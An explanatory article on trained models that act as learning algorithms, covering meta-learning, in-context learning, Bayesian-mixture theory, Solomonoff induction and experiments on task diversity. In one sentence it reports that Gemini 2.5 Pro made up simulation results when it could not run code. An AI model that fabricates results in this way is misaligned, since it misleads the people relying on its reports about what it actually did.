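# Trained models that are themselves general learning algorithms

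## What it means for a trained model to be a learning algorithm

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Usually, an engineer collects examples of one task, such as photographs labelled with the objects they show, and trains the model with gradient descent, an optimisation method that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the model's errors. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model, so it learns only during training.

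Some trained models continue to learn after training has ended. When given a few examples of a new task, they produce better answers on that task, although none of their weights change. Large language models do this, and so do much smaller models that have never processed text.

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) defines when a model counts as a learning algorithm in the supervised case, where every example comes with its correct answer. The definition applies to functions that take a set of labelled examples, D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)}, and a new input x′ (the query), and return a prediction y′. The learning algorithms are the functions whose predictions improve as D grows, which excludes, for example, any function that ignores D.

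The definition does not specify how the function works internally. Linear regression qualifies, as does the full procedure of training a neural network on D and then running it on the query. A single network with frozen weights also qualifies if it takes the examples as part of its input and uses them well, which one can check by plotting its accuracy against the number of examples it has received.

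### Two levels of learning

Suppose a model receives three pairs of numbers, (1, 5), (2, 7) and (4, 11), and then the number 6 with its partner missing. The pairs lie on the line y = 2x + 3, so the right prediction is 15. In a fresh input, the same model receives (1, 4), (2, 3) and (4, 1), then 6 again. These pairs lie on y = 5 − x, so the right prediction is now −1. A model that gets both answers right must work out the line from the pairs each time, because no single answer for 6 stored in its weights would be right in both cases. With only one pair, infinitely many lines are possible and the model has to guess. If the numbers are exact, a second pair determines the line and a third confirms it. If they are noisy, each further pair improves the estimate.

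A model learns to do this by training on many different lines. Each training step draws a random line, computes some points on it, has the model predict each point from the ones before it, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After millions of lines, memorising any one of them is no use, and the model keeps the error down by using a procedure for working out each line from its points.

There are two levels here, and they need separate names. The run that sets the weights is *outer training*. The way of learning that it leaves in the model is the *learned procedure*, which operates at *run time*, when the model is in use. Outer training draws its tasks from a *task distribution*, here a collection of lines with their frequencies. Written out, outer training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over tasks drawn from that distribution, of

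Σⱼ loss( f_θ(x₁, y₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, yⱼ₋₁, xⱼ), yⱼ ),

where f_θ is the model. The sum runs over every length of example set, so the model pays for each prediction it gets wrong while it still has few examples. Researchers call outer training of this sort *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) ran the straight-line experiment in 20 dimensions. Each hidden function multiplied each of 20 input numbers by its own random coefficient and added up the results. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 9.5 million weights. Least squares, the textbook method and the optimal one here, recovers such a function exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's squared error, divided by the number of dimensions, was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40.

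Garg and colleagues showed that the model could not have been simply storing many functions and picking the nearest. It was trained on 32 million sets of coefficients, and the best match among them would still leave an error of about 0.2. When they trained on only 10,000 distinct sets, the best match would have left an error of about 0.5, yet the model performed much as before.

A model with frozen weights can learn at run time only through changes in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from its input. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025), a doctoral thesis on learned learning algorithms, treats these activations as the learned procedure's memory, which a fast inner loop updates, while a slow outer loop updates the weights. Whatever the model learns this way is lost when the input is cleared. Improvement from examples or experience in the input, with no change to the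 weights, is usually called *in-context learning*. In some other meta-learning methods, a human writes the inner learning rule. MAML, for instance, uses outer training to find good starting weights, then adjusts them for each new task by ordinary gradient descent.

### Where the generality lies

When someone calls an AI system general or narrow, they may be describing the outer training algorithm, the finished model's *competence* (what it can already do), or the model's learned procedure, if it has one. A system can be general in one of these senses and narrow in another.

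AlphaZero is the standard example of a general training algorithm that produces specialised models. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied one algorithm, with one network design and nearly identical settings, to chess, shogi and Go. In each game the program began with random moves and learned by playing itself. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong.

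The outer algorithm can learn different games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each one. The chess instance's inputs encode a chessboard and its outputs encode chess moves, so it can't learn Go from being shown Go games. It searches at run time, trying out continuations before it moves, and it plays better with more time to search. But the search only improves its choice of moves in the game the network was trained to play. Producing a Go player requires running the outer algorithm again.

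An ordinary image classifier takes one picture and returns one of the labels fixed during training. It can't use ten labelled pictures of a new kind of object, because it has no way to take them as input. Gradient descent, which trained the classifier, is about as general as learning methods get, but the classifier itself has none of that generality.

The transformer of Garg and colleagues is the reverse. It has almost no competence before it receives any examples, because the random coefficients average to zero and so its best guess about an unknown function is zero everywhere. All its usefulness comes from the learned procedure, so the natural question about such a model is how far that procedure extends. This *reach* is the set of tasks on which the model improves as it gets more examples.

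Knowing the outer algorithm is not enough to tell what the inner one can learn, because the two can work differently. Garg and colleagues used gradient descent to train transformers on different families of functions, and the resulting models learned in different ways. One, trained on functions with only three non-zero coefficients, used that sparsity to beat least squares and roughly match Lasso, a statistical method built for such cases. Another, trained on random decision trees, learned new trees from about 100 examples, which standard tree-building methods could not do on the same problems. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how language, minds and networks build complex things from parts, notes that an inner algorithm may have its own learning rate and update rule, and biases that the outer one lacks.

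A model can be a learning algorithm without being a general one. According to Kirsch's thesis, most learned procedures are not general. Algorithms that people design, such as gradient descent, work on a very wide range of problems, whereas most meta-learned ones learn extremely fast on tasks like those in their outer training and poorly on anything else. In one exception, Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on scrambled images of handwritten digits, and it could then learn from labelled pictures of clothing.

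### From a 1987 thesis to GPT-3

The idea of learning to learn dates back to at least the 1980s. Schmidhuber (1987), in his diploma thesis *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, proposed that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. He conceded that the computers of the day were too weak for his more ambitious scheme. Researchers later showed that a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, can execute a learning algorithm with its weights fixed. They searched for such networks with genetic algorithms, which kept the networks small. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, used gradient descent instead. At each step their network, an LSTM with 5,373 weights, received a new input and the correct answer to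 the previous one, so it could work out its last error. After outer training on 128 quadratic functions of two variables, it could approximate a new one from about 35 examples. The term "in-context learning" arrived with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put up to about a hundred worked examples of a task into GPT-3's input, without changing its weights, and found that it sometimes matched models trained specifically for the task. They described this as the inner loop of meta-learning.

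### Explicit training and emergence

An important difference between GPT-3 and the network of 2001 is that nobody had trained GPT-3 on sets of examples. Its outer training consisted of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) describes the ability to learn from context as *emergent* in language models because neither the architecture nor the objective was designed to produce it, whereas in the older work the designers built the training regime to reward it.

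Emergent learners can also do the line task. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3, working from examples in its prompt, matched or slightly beat Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method. GPT-3 also improved over a series of related problems, probably because its *prior*, the weight it gives each possible task before seeing any examples of it, had shifted towards the kind of function in the earlier problems.

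*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model to predict text almost inevitably produces a learner. The training loss on a sequence is a sum with one term per token, and each term measures how well the model predicts that token from everything before it. To minimise the sum, a model must get every term as low as the data permit. If the data's statistics stay the same from one position to the next, the lowest achievable uncertainty about the next token never rises as context accumulates, and it usually falls. It doesn't fall if all the training data are tosses of one biased coin, because there is nothing to learn from earlier tosses in the context. But if the data mix stories about Harry Potter with stories about Willy Wonka, the opening words help to show which kind of story this is, and a well-trained model has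 to use them.

The argument is sound for data like the training data, but Riechers and colleagues leave open whether models can learn outside that range. It also establishes only a fairly weak form of learning. Telling two known kinds of story apart is *task retrieval*, in which the model uses the examples to identify something it already has from training. *Task learning*, in which the model works out something new, is a stronger achievement. Brown and colleagues carefully defined their terms to cover both. Later evidence shows that language models do more than recall particular sequences. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reports that models trained on web text can follow patterns made of randomly ordered tokens, which they are unlikely to have memorised.

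Researchers also disagree about how much the term "in-context learning" should cover. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, count any case in which context lowers the loss on later predictions, including following an instruction or working out what a pronoun refers to. Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, require the model to infer a mapping from a few input-output pairs and apply it to a new input. The broad definition shows what these abilities have in common. The stricter one is more informative about whether a model can learn a new task, because retrieval alone can lower the loss.

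Breslow and colleagues also think that explicitly training a model to learn yields a learner for one family of tasks, while emergent learning is far more likely to carry over to unseen ones. They cite a model trained on linear functions and cosines that failed on combinations of the two. But they concede that recent robotics work, in which explicit training succeeded outside the training range, casts doubt on this contrast. Older results do too. For example, a transformer that Garg and colleagues trained only on functions computed by small neural networks could also learn linear functions. Training on rich natural data doesn't guarantee emergent learning either, since Breslow and colleagues found none in a chess model and only a weak effect in music. How a model acquired its learning ability is therefore a poor guide to which tasks it can learn, so the range of tasks has to be measured.

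### What "narrow" can describe

A model may be narrow in its training data, its input format, or the range of tasks it can perform or learn. AlphaZero's chess player is narrow in all three, but a model with a learned procedure can be narrow in some of these ways and not others. Breslow and colleagues took 100 transformations of eight-bit strings, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit, and encoded them as nucleotides for a model trained on DNA. The model's training data and input format are highly specialised, but the tasks have nothing to do with biology.

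An input format can also restrict a learner more than its procedure does. Garg and colleagues' transformer takes examples with 20 input numbers each, so it can't accept a problem with 30, however simple. Kirsch and colleagues name fixed input and output sizes as a limitation of their own model. Whether such systems are "narrow" depends on which of these properties the word refers to, and on how many problems of interest people can convert to the format the model accepts.

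## Why an ideally trained learner is limited by its training tasks

If outer training has reduced a model's loss to its lowest possible value, we can work out from theory, without measurement, what the model can learn from any examples that training could have produced, because the task distribution alone determines what it predicts after seeing them. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) showed that such a model predicts by Bayesian inference. It starts with a weight for each possible task and reweights the tasks according to how well each one predicted the data so far.

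### From log loss to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose that each task is a source that emits a sequence of symbols, such as a coin with a fixed chance of heads. Outer training picks a source ν with probability w_ν and has it emit a sequence x₁, …, xₙ. The model, ρ, gives a probability for each symbol after seeing the earlier ones. Its penalty is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that actually came. Because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the sequence, the total penalty is

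−Σₜ log₂ ρ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = −log₂ ρ(x₁…xₙ).

Nothing in the input tells the model which source is at work. If two sources emit the same sequence, the model gives the same predictions and pays the same penalty, so its average loss depends only on how often each sequence turns up overall. That overall frequency is the *mixture*

ξ(x) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability that source ν emits x. The average loss then splits into two parts:

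average loss = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ).

The first part, the entropy of the mixture, measures how unpredictable the sequences are, and no model can reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss that results when the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies. It equals the average of log₂ ξ(x)/ρ(x) over sequences drawn from the mixture. It is never negative and is zero only when ρ equals ξ, so a model with the lowest possible loss must reproduce the mixture.

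A mixture sounds like a fixed average over all the tasks, but its predictions adapt. To get the prediction for the next symbol, divide the mixture's probability for the sequence including that symbol by its probability for the sequence without it. Writing h for the symbols seen so far, this gives

ξ(xₜ | h) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) ν(xₜ | h), where w_ν(h) = w_ν ν(h) / ξ(h).

The second formula is Bayes' rule. Each source starts with a prior weight equal to its frequency in outer training. After each new symbol, the rule multiplies each source's weight by the probability that source gave the symbol, then rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives the *posterior* weights. A trained network's predictions have to agree with this formula, but the network need not contain anything that looks like it.

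The same formulas limit how much the learner can lose on any one task. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w_μ μ(x), so it is at least w_μ μ(x) for every sequence x. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of predicting with the true source μ by at most log₂(1/w_μ) bits, however long the sequence. A similar bound holds for squared error, which at each step is the sum of the squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next symbol. The expected total over all steps is at most ln(1/w_μ). For a task that made up one millionth of outer training, this bound is about 14 even over an endless sequence, so the errors must eventually shrink toward zero.

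If a task has zero weight, 1/w_μ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight, so no amount of data can raise it above zero. The learner may still do well on the task if some source in its prior behaves almost identically, but otherwise more examples won't bring its predictions close to the correct ones.

### Two coin learners

Suppose two learners are ideally trained. The first saw only coins with a heads probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, equally often. The second saw coins with every heads probability between 0 and 1, equally often. Both now watch a coin whose heads probability is 0.95.

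The first learner starts with a weight of one third on each of its coins and predicts heads with probability 0.50. One head multiplies the weights by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They rescale to 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and the prediction rises to 0.62. After 19 heads and 1 tail, the 0.8 coin has more than 99.9% of the weight. For the second learner, Bayes' rule reduces to Laplace's rule, which gives the probability of heads as (1 + heads)/(2 + flips), or 20/22 after the same 20 flips.

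| Flips seen | Three-coin learner | All-biases learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 head | 0.620 | 0.667 |
| 19 heads, 1 tail | 0.800 | 0.909 |
| 190 heads, 10 tails | 0.800 | 0.946 |
| 1,900 heads, 100 tails | 0.800 | 0.950 |

The three-coin learner learns which coin in its prior is closest to the real one, but then stays at 0.80. Its loss on each further flip is about 0.14 bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the true bias, which adds up to about 136 bits over 1,000 flips. The all-biases learner's total excess loss is at most log₂(n + 1) bits over n flips, which is less than 10 bits for 1,000 flips.

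The second learner also gives the exact value 0.95 a weight of zero, because it spreads its prior over infinitely many values. It still succeeds because biases very close to 0.95 together have some weight and predict almost the same thing. An ideal learner can therefore master a task that never appeared in outer training. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) likewise exclude an unseen coin bias from their definition of a substantially novel task. They add that novelty is hard to judge for large language models, because nobody can write down their training distribution.

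A learner with a narrow prior learns faster on the tasks that prior covers. On a coin of bias 0.8, the three-coin learner's total extra loss from not knowing the bias never exceeds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while the all-biases learner's grows slowly without limit.

Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips from coins of uniformly random bias, for which Laplace's rule is the ideal predictor. They then tried to adapt the networks to new coins by placing a short prefix before the flips. For a single coin of bias 0.2, they found a six-element prefix that made the network's predictions optimal, though it consisted of arbitrary vectors rather than flips. But for a fifty-fifty mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, no prefix worked, even though the training range included both biases. Under a uniform prior, any sequence of flips produces a posterior over biases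 with a single peak, but the mixture requires two. Some methods that changed the network's weights did succeed. Even when a prior covers every task, then, examples can't always turn it into the right prior for a new mixture of those tasks.

Other experiments suggest that ordinary training comes close to the ideal when the task distribution is simple and known. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with exact Bayesian solutions on prediction and gambling tasks. The networks behaved like the Bayesian solutions, and each could approximately simulate the other's internal computation. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes a transformer trained on 12.8 million prompts from an equal mixture of two families of regression problems. On 1,000 test prompts, its gap from the exact Bayesian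 predictor was below 0.01.

On tasks outside outer training, some transformers do better than the ideal learner (the Bayesian mixture) would, because they have not learned to match its predictions exactly.

### Solomonoff induction

If the three-coin learner fails because its prior covers too few sources, the obvious remedy is a prior that covers more. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every source a computer program could simulate.

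*Solomonoff induction* is Bayesian prediction with a prior defined using a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If the machine's program is made of random bits, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs get more weight than long ones. The prior probability of a sequence x is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output begins with x. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as considering every computable hypothesis, preferring the simpler ones, and updating by Bayes' rule.

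The weight of a source μ is now roughly 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. With this weight, the earlier bound on the total squared error becomes K(μ) ln 2. If the shortest program for a source has 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693, even over an endless sequence. Every computable source has a positive weight, so the method eventually learns any of them.

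No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues list three obstacles: there are infinitely many programs, some of them run forever, and outputs can be endless. The second is the hardest to overcome, because no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. The usual compromise is to limit the programs' length, running time and output length, which gives a computable prior that approaches Solomonoff's as the limits grow. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of programs limited in this way.

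Solomonoff's prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Switching machines changes K(μ) by at most a constant, but Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, points out that a bad enough choice can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. Young also notes that Solomonoff induction has no training phase and predicts a single sequence from a fixed prior, whereas a language model gets its prior from a dataset. To model training, Young puts a prior over all universal machines, updates it on the dataset, and proves that the resulting class of predictors is the same as Solomonoff's.

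Researchers disagree about how closely real models resemble this ideal. The review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting the next token across diverse tasks trains a model to find the regularities that generated its data, much as Solomonoff induction does. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) replies that a low prediction loss doesn't show that a model weights hypotheses by program length, because a predictor can favour statistically simple sequences without doing so. The objection fits the derivation above, in which a low loss on a given mixture leads to that mixture's prior and no other, so a network trained on three coins will not acquire a prior over programs however low its loss.

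### Nearly ideal models and rare tasks

No real network reaches the lowest possible loss. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) ask how much of the guarantee still holds when a model only comes close to that loss. They assume that the model's total log loss, averaged over the task distribution, is within η bits of the minimum, so D(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η.

Averaged over tasks in proportion to their prior weights, the damage is small. The model's total squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most η ln 2. For a single task of weight w, the bound is much worse:

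total squared error ≤ 1.1 × ( log₂(1/w) + η/w ), approximately.

The first term is the old guarantee, up to a constant. The second is new and can be very large for a rare task. If w is one in a million and η is only 0.01 bits, the first term is about 20 and the second is 10,000. Li and Teng prove that no better analysis could remove the second term. Under Solomonoff's prior, for any positive η, there are infinitely many sources for which some model within η of the ideal has an error on the order of the second term.

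The proof builds such a model by worsening the ideal one's predictions where this hardly affects the average loss. It takes a rare source that always emits the same binary sequence, and chooses a prefix of that sequence that has a very small probability q under the whole mixture. The model matches the ideal predictor except after this prefix, where fifty-fifty guesses replace the next N predictions along the sequence. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only in the fraction q of cases where the prefix appears, so the average loss rises by at most qN. About η/q predictions can therefore be replaced while keeping the increase within η. But the rare source always produces this prefix, so on that source the model makes all N bad guesses, each with a squared error of ½.

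If q is also one in a million, an allowance of 0.01 bits permits 10,000 ruined predictions and a total squared error of 5,000, compared with less than 14 for the ideal predictor. Weighting by the task's frequency reduces the 5,000 to 0.005, too little to show up in an average score. When q is close to w, almost every occurrence of the prefix comes from the rare source, so these errors come when an ideal learner would already have identified the task and could predict it well.

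The theorem shows that a learner can have a good average despite such failures, not that gradient descent produces them. A real network uses much of the same machinery for many tasks, and this may protect the rare ones. Checking whether it does requires testing the rare tasks separately, because neither the training loss nor a benchmark that samples tasks at their training frequencies is enough to tell.

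Giving a family of tasks a larger share of outer training improves the guarantee for that family. Li and Teng show that if the family makes up a fraction λ of outer training, the extra error averaged over it is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ. This depends on the family's total share, so each task in it can be rare. Raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred cuts the second term in the example from 10,000 to 1. Li and Teng take this as a reason to add real or synthetic data for important tasks that are scarce in training. With η held fixed, however, increasing one family's share weakens the guarantee for everything else. The theorem also doesn't cover a family with no share, because η/λ is then infinite.

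### Whether language models are Bayesian

Language models also minimise log loss over a vast mixture of sources, so the derivation should apply to them to the extent that their training succeeds. In 2022, Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor trained on a certain mixture of artificial languages learns in context by implicit Bayesian inference. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper, cautions that the theorem depends on specific assumptions and doesn't show that arbitrary prompts in natural language lead to Bayesian inference. Since the mixture behind web text is unknown, researchers have mostly tested language models on small problems whose Bayesian answers they can calculate.

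*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports the best-known negative result. It tested the *martingale property*, which a Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. A learner with this property can't change its prediction, on average, by generating imaginary data from its own predictions and learning from it. The all-biases coin learner has this property. After 19 heads and 1 tail, it predicts heads with probability 20/22. If it draws the next flip from its own prediction and learns from it, its prediction rises to 21/23 with probability 20/22 and falls to 20/23 with probability 2/22, which averages to 20/22.

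Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Over 25 further flips, most models behaved as a Bayesian learner would, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further flips, departures from Bayesian behavior became more frequent. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a test that described patients' symptoms and diseases in words. In some models, uncertainty also shrank too slowly as data accumulated. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

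That conclusion is right for a learner that treats the data as unordered. But order matters in most text, so the models' predictions may still be consistent with the mixture they were trained on. An ideal predictor of web text would give some weight to the possibility that a list of flips has a pattern or is about to end, so it could violate the martingale property. *Position* (2026), a paper on Bayesian methods for AI agents, likewise suggests that departures from Bayesian inference may stem from mixed training data and prompt design.

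In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues measure how much prediction accuracy models lose by responding to the order of examples when they shouldn't. They showed two Qwen2.5 models 256 random symbols, blended 1% of uniform guessing into the models' probabilities, and compared the next prediction with the exact Bayesian one. The extra loss was 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction. The models were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the simple frequency of each symbol so far, especially when they had seen few examples. This is good evidence of nearly Bayesian prediction on simple random sequences. But the measured loss is an average, and Li and Teng's theorem shows that a low average guarantees little about rare cases.

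Results on coin flips don't fully agree. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires and go wrong mainly because they start from a poor prior. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models up to 100 flips, one per turn, and compared their predictions with Laplace's rule. Smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones frequently became overconfident and moved towards 0 or 1. A poor prior can't easily explain this overconfidence, because its influence should fade as the flips accumulate.

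Models do much better when they reason in writing before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds in which a model had to identify one of eight fictional protein classes from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt stated the prior weights and all the relevant probabilities. Without reasoning, every model gave weights far from the correct posterior and ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than a Bayesian agent. With reasoning, three recent open models came close to the correct weights. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could not run code, but matched the Bayesian agent once it had a Python environment.

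These models were explicitly applying Bayes' rule to hypotheses supplied in the prompt. This can make up for a poor learned procedure whenever someone can write down the right hypotheses. But it doesn't show which hypotheses outer training has built into the model, and those determine what the model can learn from examples alone.

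## How the number and variety of training tasks decide what is learned

An ideally trained learner can't learn a task that lies outside its prior. Real networks only approximate that ideal, and some do learn such tasks. Whether they do depends largely on how many tasks outer training includes and how widely those tasks differ.

### Thousands of tasks from one set of digits

Meta-learning needs many tasks, and ready-made ones are scarce. Kirsch and colleagues made theirs from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. For each task they drew a random matrix and multiplied every image by it, so that each new pixel was a random weighted sum of all the old ones. They also shuffled the labels, so that in one task every 3 might carry the label 7. The transformed images look like noise to a person, but two images of the same digit still tend to resemble each other more than images of different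 digits do. A learner that has seen some labelled examples can use that resemblance to label new images.

For comparison, an ordinary network was given one scrambled image at a time, with no examples. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, as one would expect if it had to store each task separately. But a transformer that saw labelled examples before each prediction could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including new ones, once it was large enough and had trained on enough tasks.

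Kirsch and colleagues then varied the number of training tasks and measured how much the transformer's accuracy rose between its first prediction in a sequence and its last. With few tasks it didn't rise, because the model had memorised them and could identify both the task and the label from a single scrambled image. With more tasks, accuracy rose as the examples accumulated, but only on tasks from training, so the model was using the examples to identify which training task it had been given. Accuracy also rose on new scramblings of the digits and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing, but only with at least 8,192 training tasks.

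The number of tasks needed for general learning depends on the set-up. When Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on about 6,000 tasks, some runs memorised the tasks and others learned a general method, although only the random seed differed. In another configuration, 16,384 tasks were still too few. The number of tasks made little difference for VSML, an earlier learner whose many small parts share the same weights. VSML was designed to be unaffected by the order of inputs and labels, while the plain transformer had to learn this property from thousands of scrambled tasks.

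More tasks also made training harder. In one experiment with 65,536 tasks, the loss barely fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Adding tasks lengthened this plateau, and some runs were still on it when training ended. Keeping the labels in one fixed order for part of each batch removed the plateau, apparently because it gave the model something easy to memorise first.

For their main test on other datasets, Kirsch and colleagues trained a model on about 34 million MNIST tasks. They then showed it 99 labelled examples from a dataset and asked it to label the hundredth. The table gives the accuracy of the transformer, gradient descent and VSML.

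| Dataset | Transformer | Gradient descent | VSML |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 74% | 70% | 79% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 62% | 51% | 68% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53% | 38% | 55% |
| CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | 19% | 15% | 24% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15% | 10% | 17% |
| Random inputs and labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each dataset has ten classes, so guessing gives about 10%. The Fashion MNIST result is the most impressive, since a model trained directly on tasks from that dataset did no better. The perfect score on random data is less impressive because that dataset had only ten points. After 99 examples, the model had almost certainly seen the query before and needed only to recall its label.

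The gradient descent baseline was also fairly weak. The best version Kirsch and colleagues found trained a classifier with no hidden layers, updating its weights once for each example as it arrived. The transformer learned faster, but the comparison doesn't show how it would compare with a larger network that could go over the examples many times.

The transformer did little better than chance on photographs, and much of the difficulty came from working with raw pixels. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the images through a network trained to recognise photographs, a transformer meta-trained only on MNIST reached about 45% on CIFAR10 from 100 examples. The learned procedure therefore extended to photographs, but it needed the pretrained network's features to learn well from so few examples.

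### How many tasks are enough

Nobody knows the best possible score on scrambled digits, so those experiments can't show how close the model came to an ideal learner. Raventós, Paul and colleagues used linear regression, for which the ideal is known, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task was a hidden vector w of eight coefficients, and a transformer saw up to 16 examples of the form y = w·x plus noise. They drew M vectors once from a normal distribution and trained the model only on those M tasks.

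The ideal learner for this training set keeps a list of the M vectors. It estimates w as a weighted average of them, giving each vector wᵢ a weight proportional to

exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. No other predictor has a lower expected training loss. But a learner that should handle any vector from the bell curve ought to use ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls its estimate slightly toward zero:

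ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here the rows of X are the inputs seen so far and y contains their outputs. The formula contains no list of tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the list-keeping learner and did badly on new vectors. As the number of tasks M grew, it moved toward ridge regression much faster than the list-keeping learner did. With tens of thousands of tasks it was close to optimal on new vectors, though its training loss was higher than the list would have given. It had the opportunity to memorise the tasks, because with 32,768 tasks and 128 million training sequences it saw each one about 3,900 times.

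Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training longer on the same tasks. Extra training made the model more like the list-keeping learner below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks with 8 coefficients, and it roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of coefficients, first to 16 and then to 32.

That growth is slow, whereas the number of vectors needed to fill a space densely grows exponentially with its dimension, so the transformer can't simply have been finding a near neighbour among its training tasks. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer might be keeping a blurred list, in which each stored vector represents a small cloud of similar ones. A learner that works this way did worse on new tasks than the transformer, even with the best possible amount of blur.

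### Why models switch between memorising and generalising

These results don't explain why gradient descent would ever favour generalising if memorising gives the lower loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the choice as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The paper compares a *memorising predictor*, whose prior contains only the training tasks, with a *generalising predictor*, whose prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. In the earlier coin example, the three-coin learner is a memorising predictor and the all-biases learner is a generalising one.

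Their model treats outer training as a gradual weighing of these two predictors. The log odds in favour of memorising are

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α come from fitting the formula to trained models, as does a third constant inside ΔC. At the start N is small, so the penalty dominates and the simpler, generalising predictor wins. As training continues, the loss term grows and can overtake the penalty.

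With more training tasks, the model generalises for longer before it starts to memorise. This is because a longer list of tasks is more complex to store, which raises ΔC. It also leaves fewer gaps between tasks, so the two predictions are more similar and ΔL shrinks.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on transformers trained to predict draws from urns, do linear regression and classify items. Across 72 combinations of settings, it closely matched the transformers' predictions, explaining on average 97% of the variance in the regression tasks. It also captured the tendency of wider networks to memorise more. This is strong support for the trade-off, although they chose settings in which two predictors account for nearly all behaviour. They also had to estimate each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data, and this estimate need not reflect how hard the predictor is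 for a transformer to implement.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the order in which the generalising and specialised solutions appear, without fitted constants. Their training data are documents, each generated from one of D topics, where a topic is a list of probabilities for K possible words. The generalising solution is Laplace's rule extended to K outcomes. After t words, it gives each possible next word a probability of (count + 1)/(t + K), where count is the number of times that word has already appeared in the document. This formula is the same whatever the topics are. The specialised solution identifies the document's topic and then predicts words using the stored probabilities for that topic.

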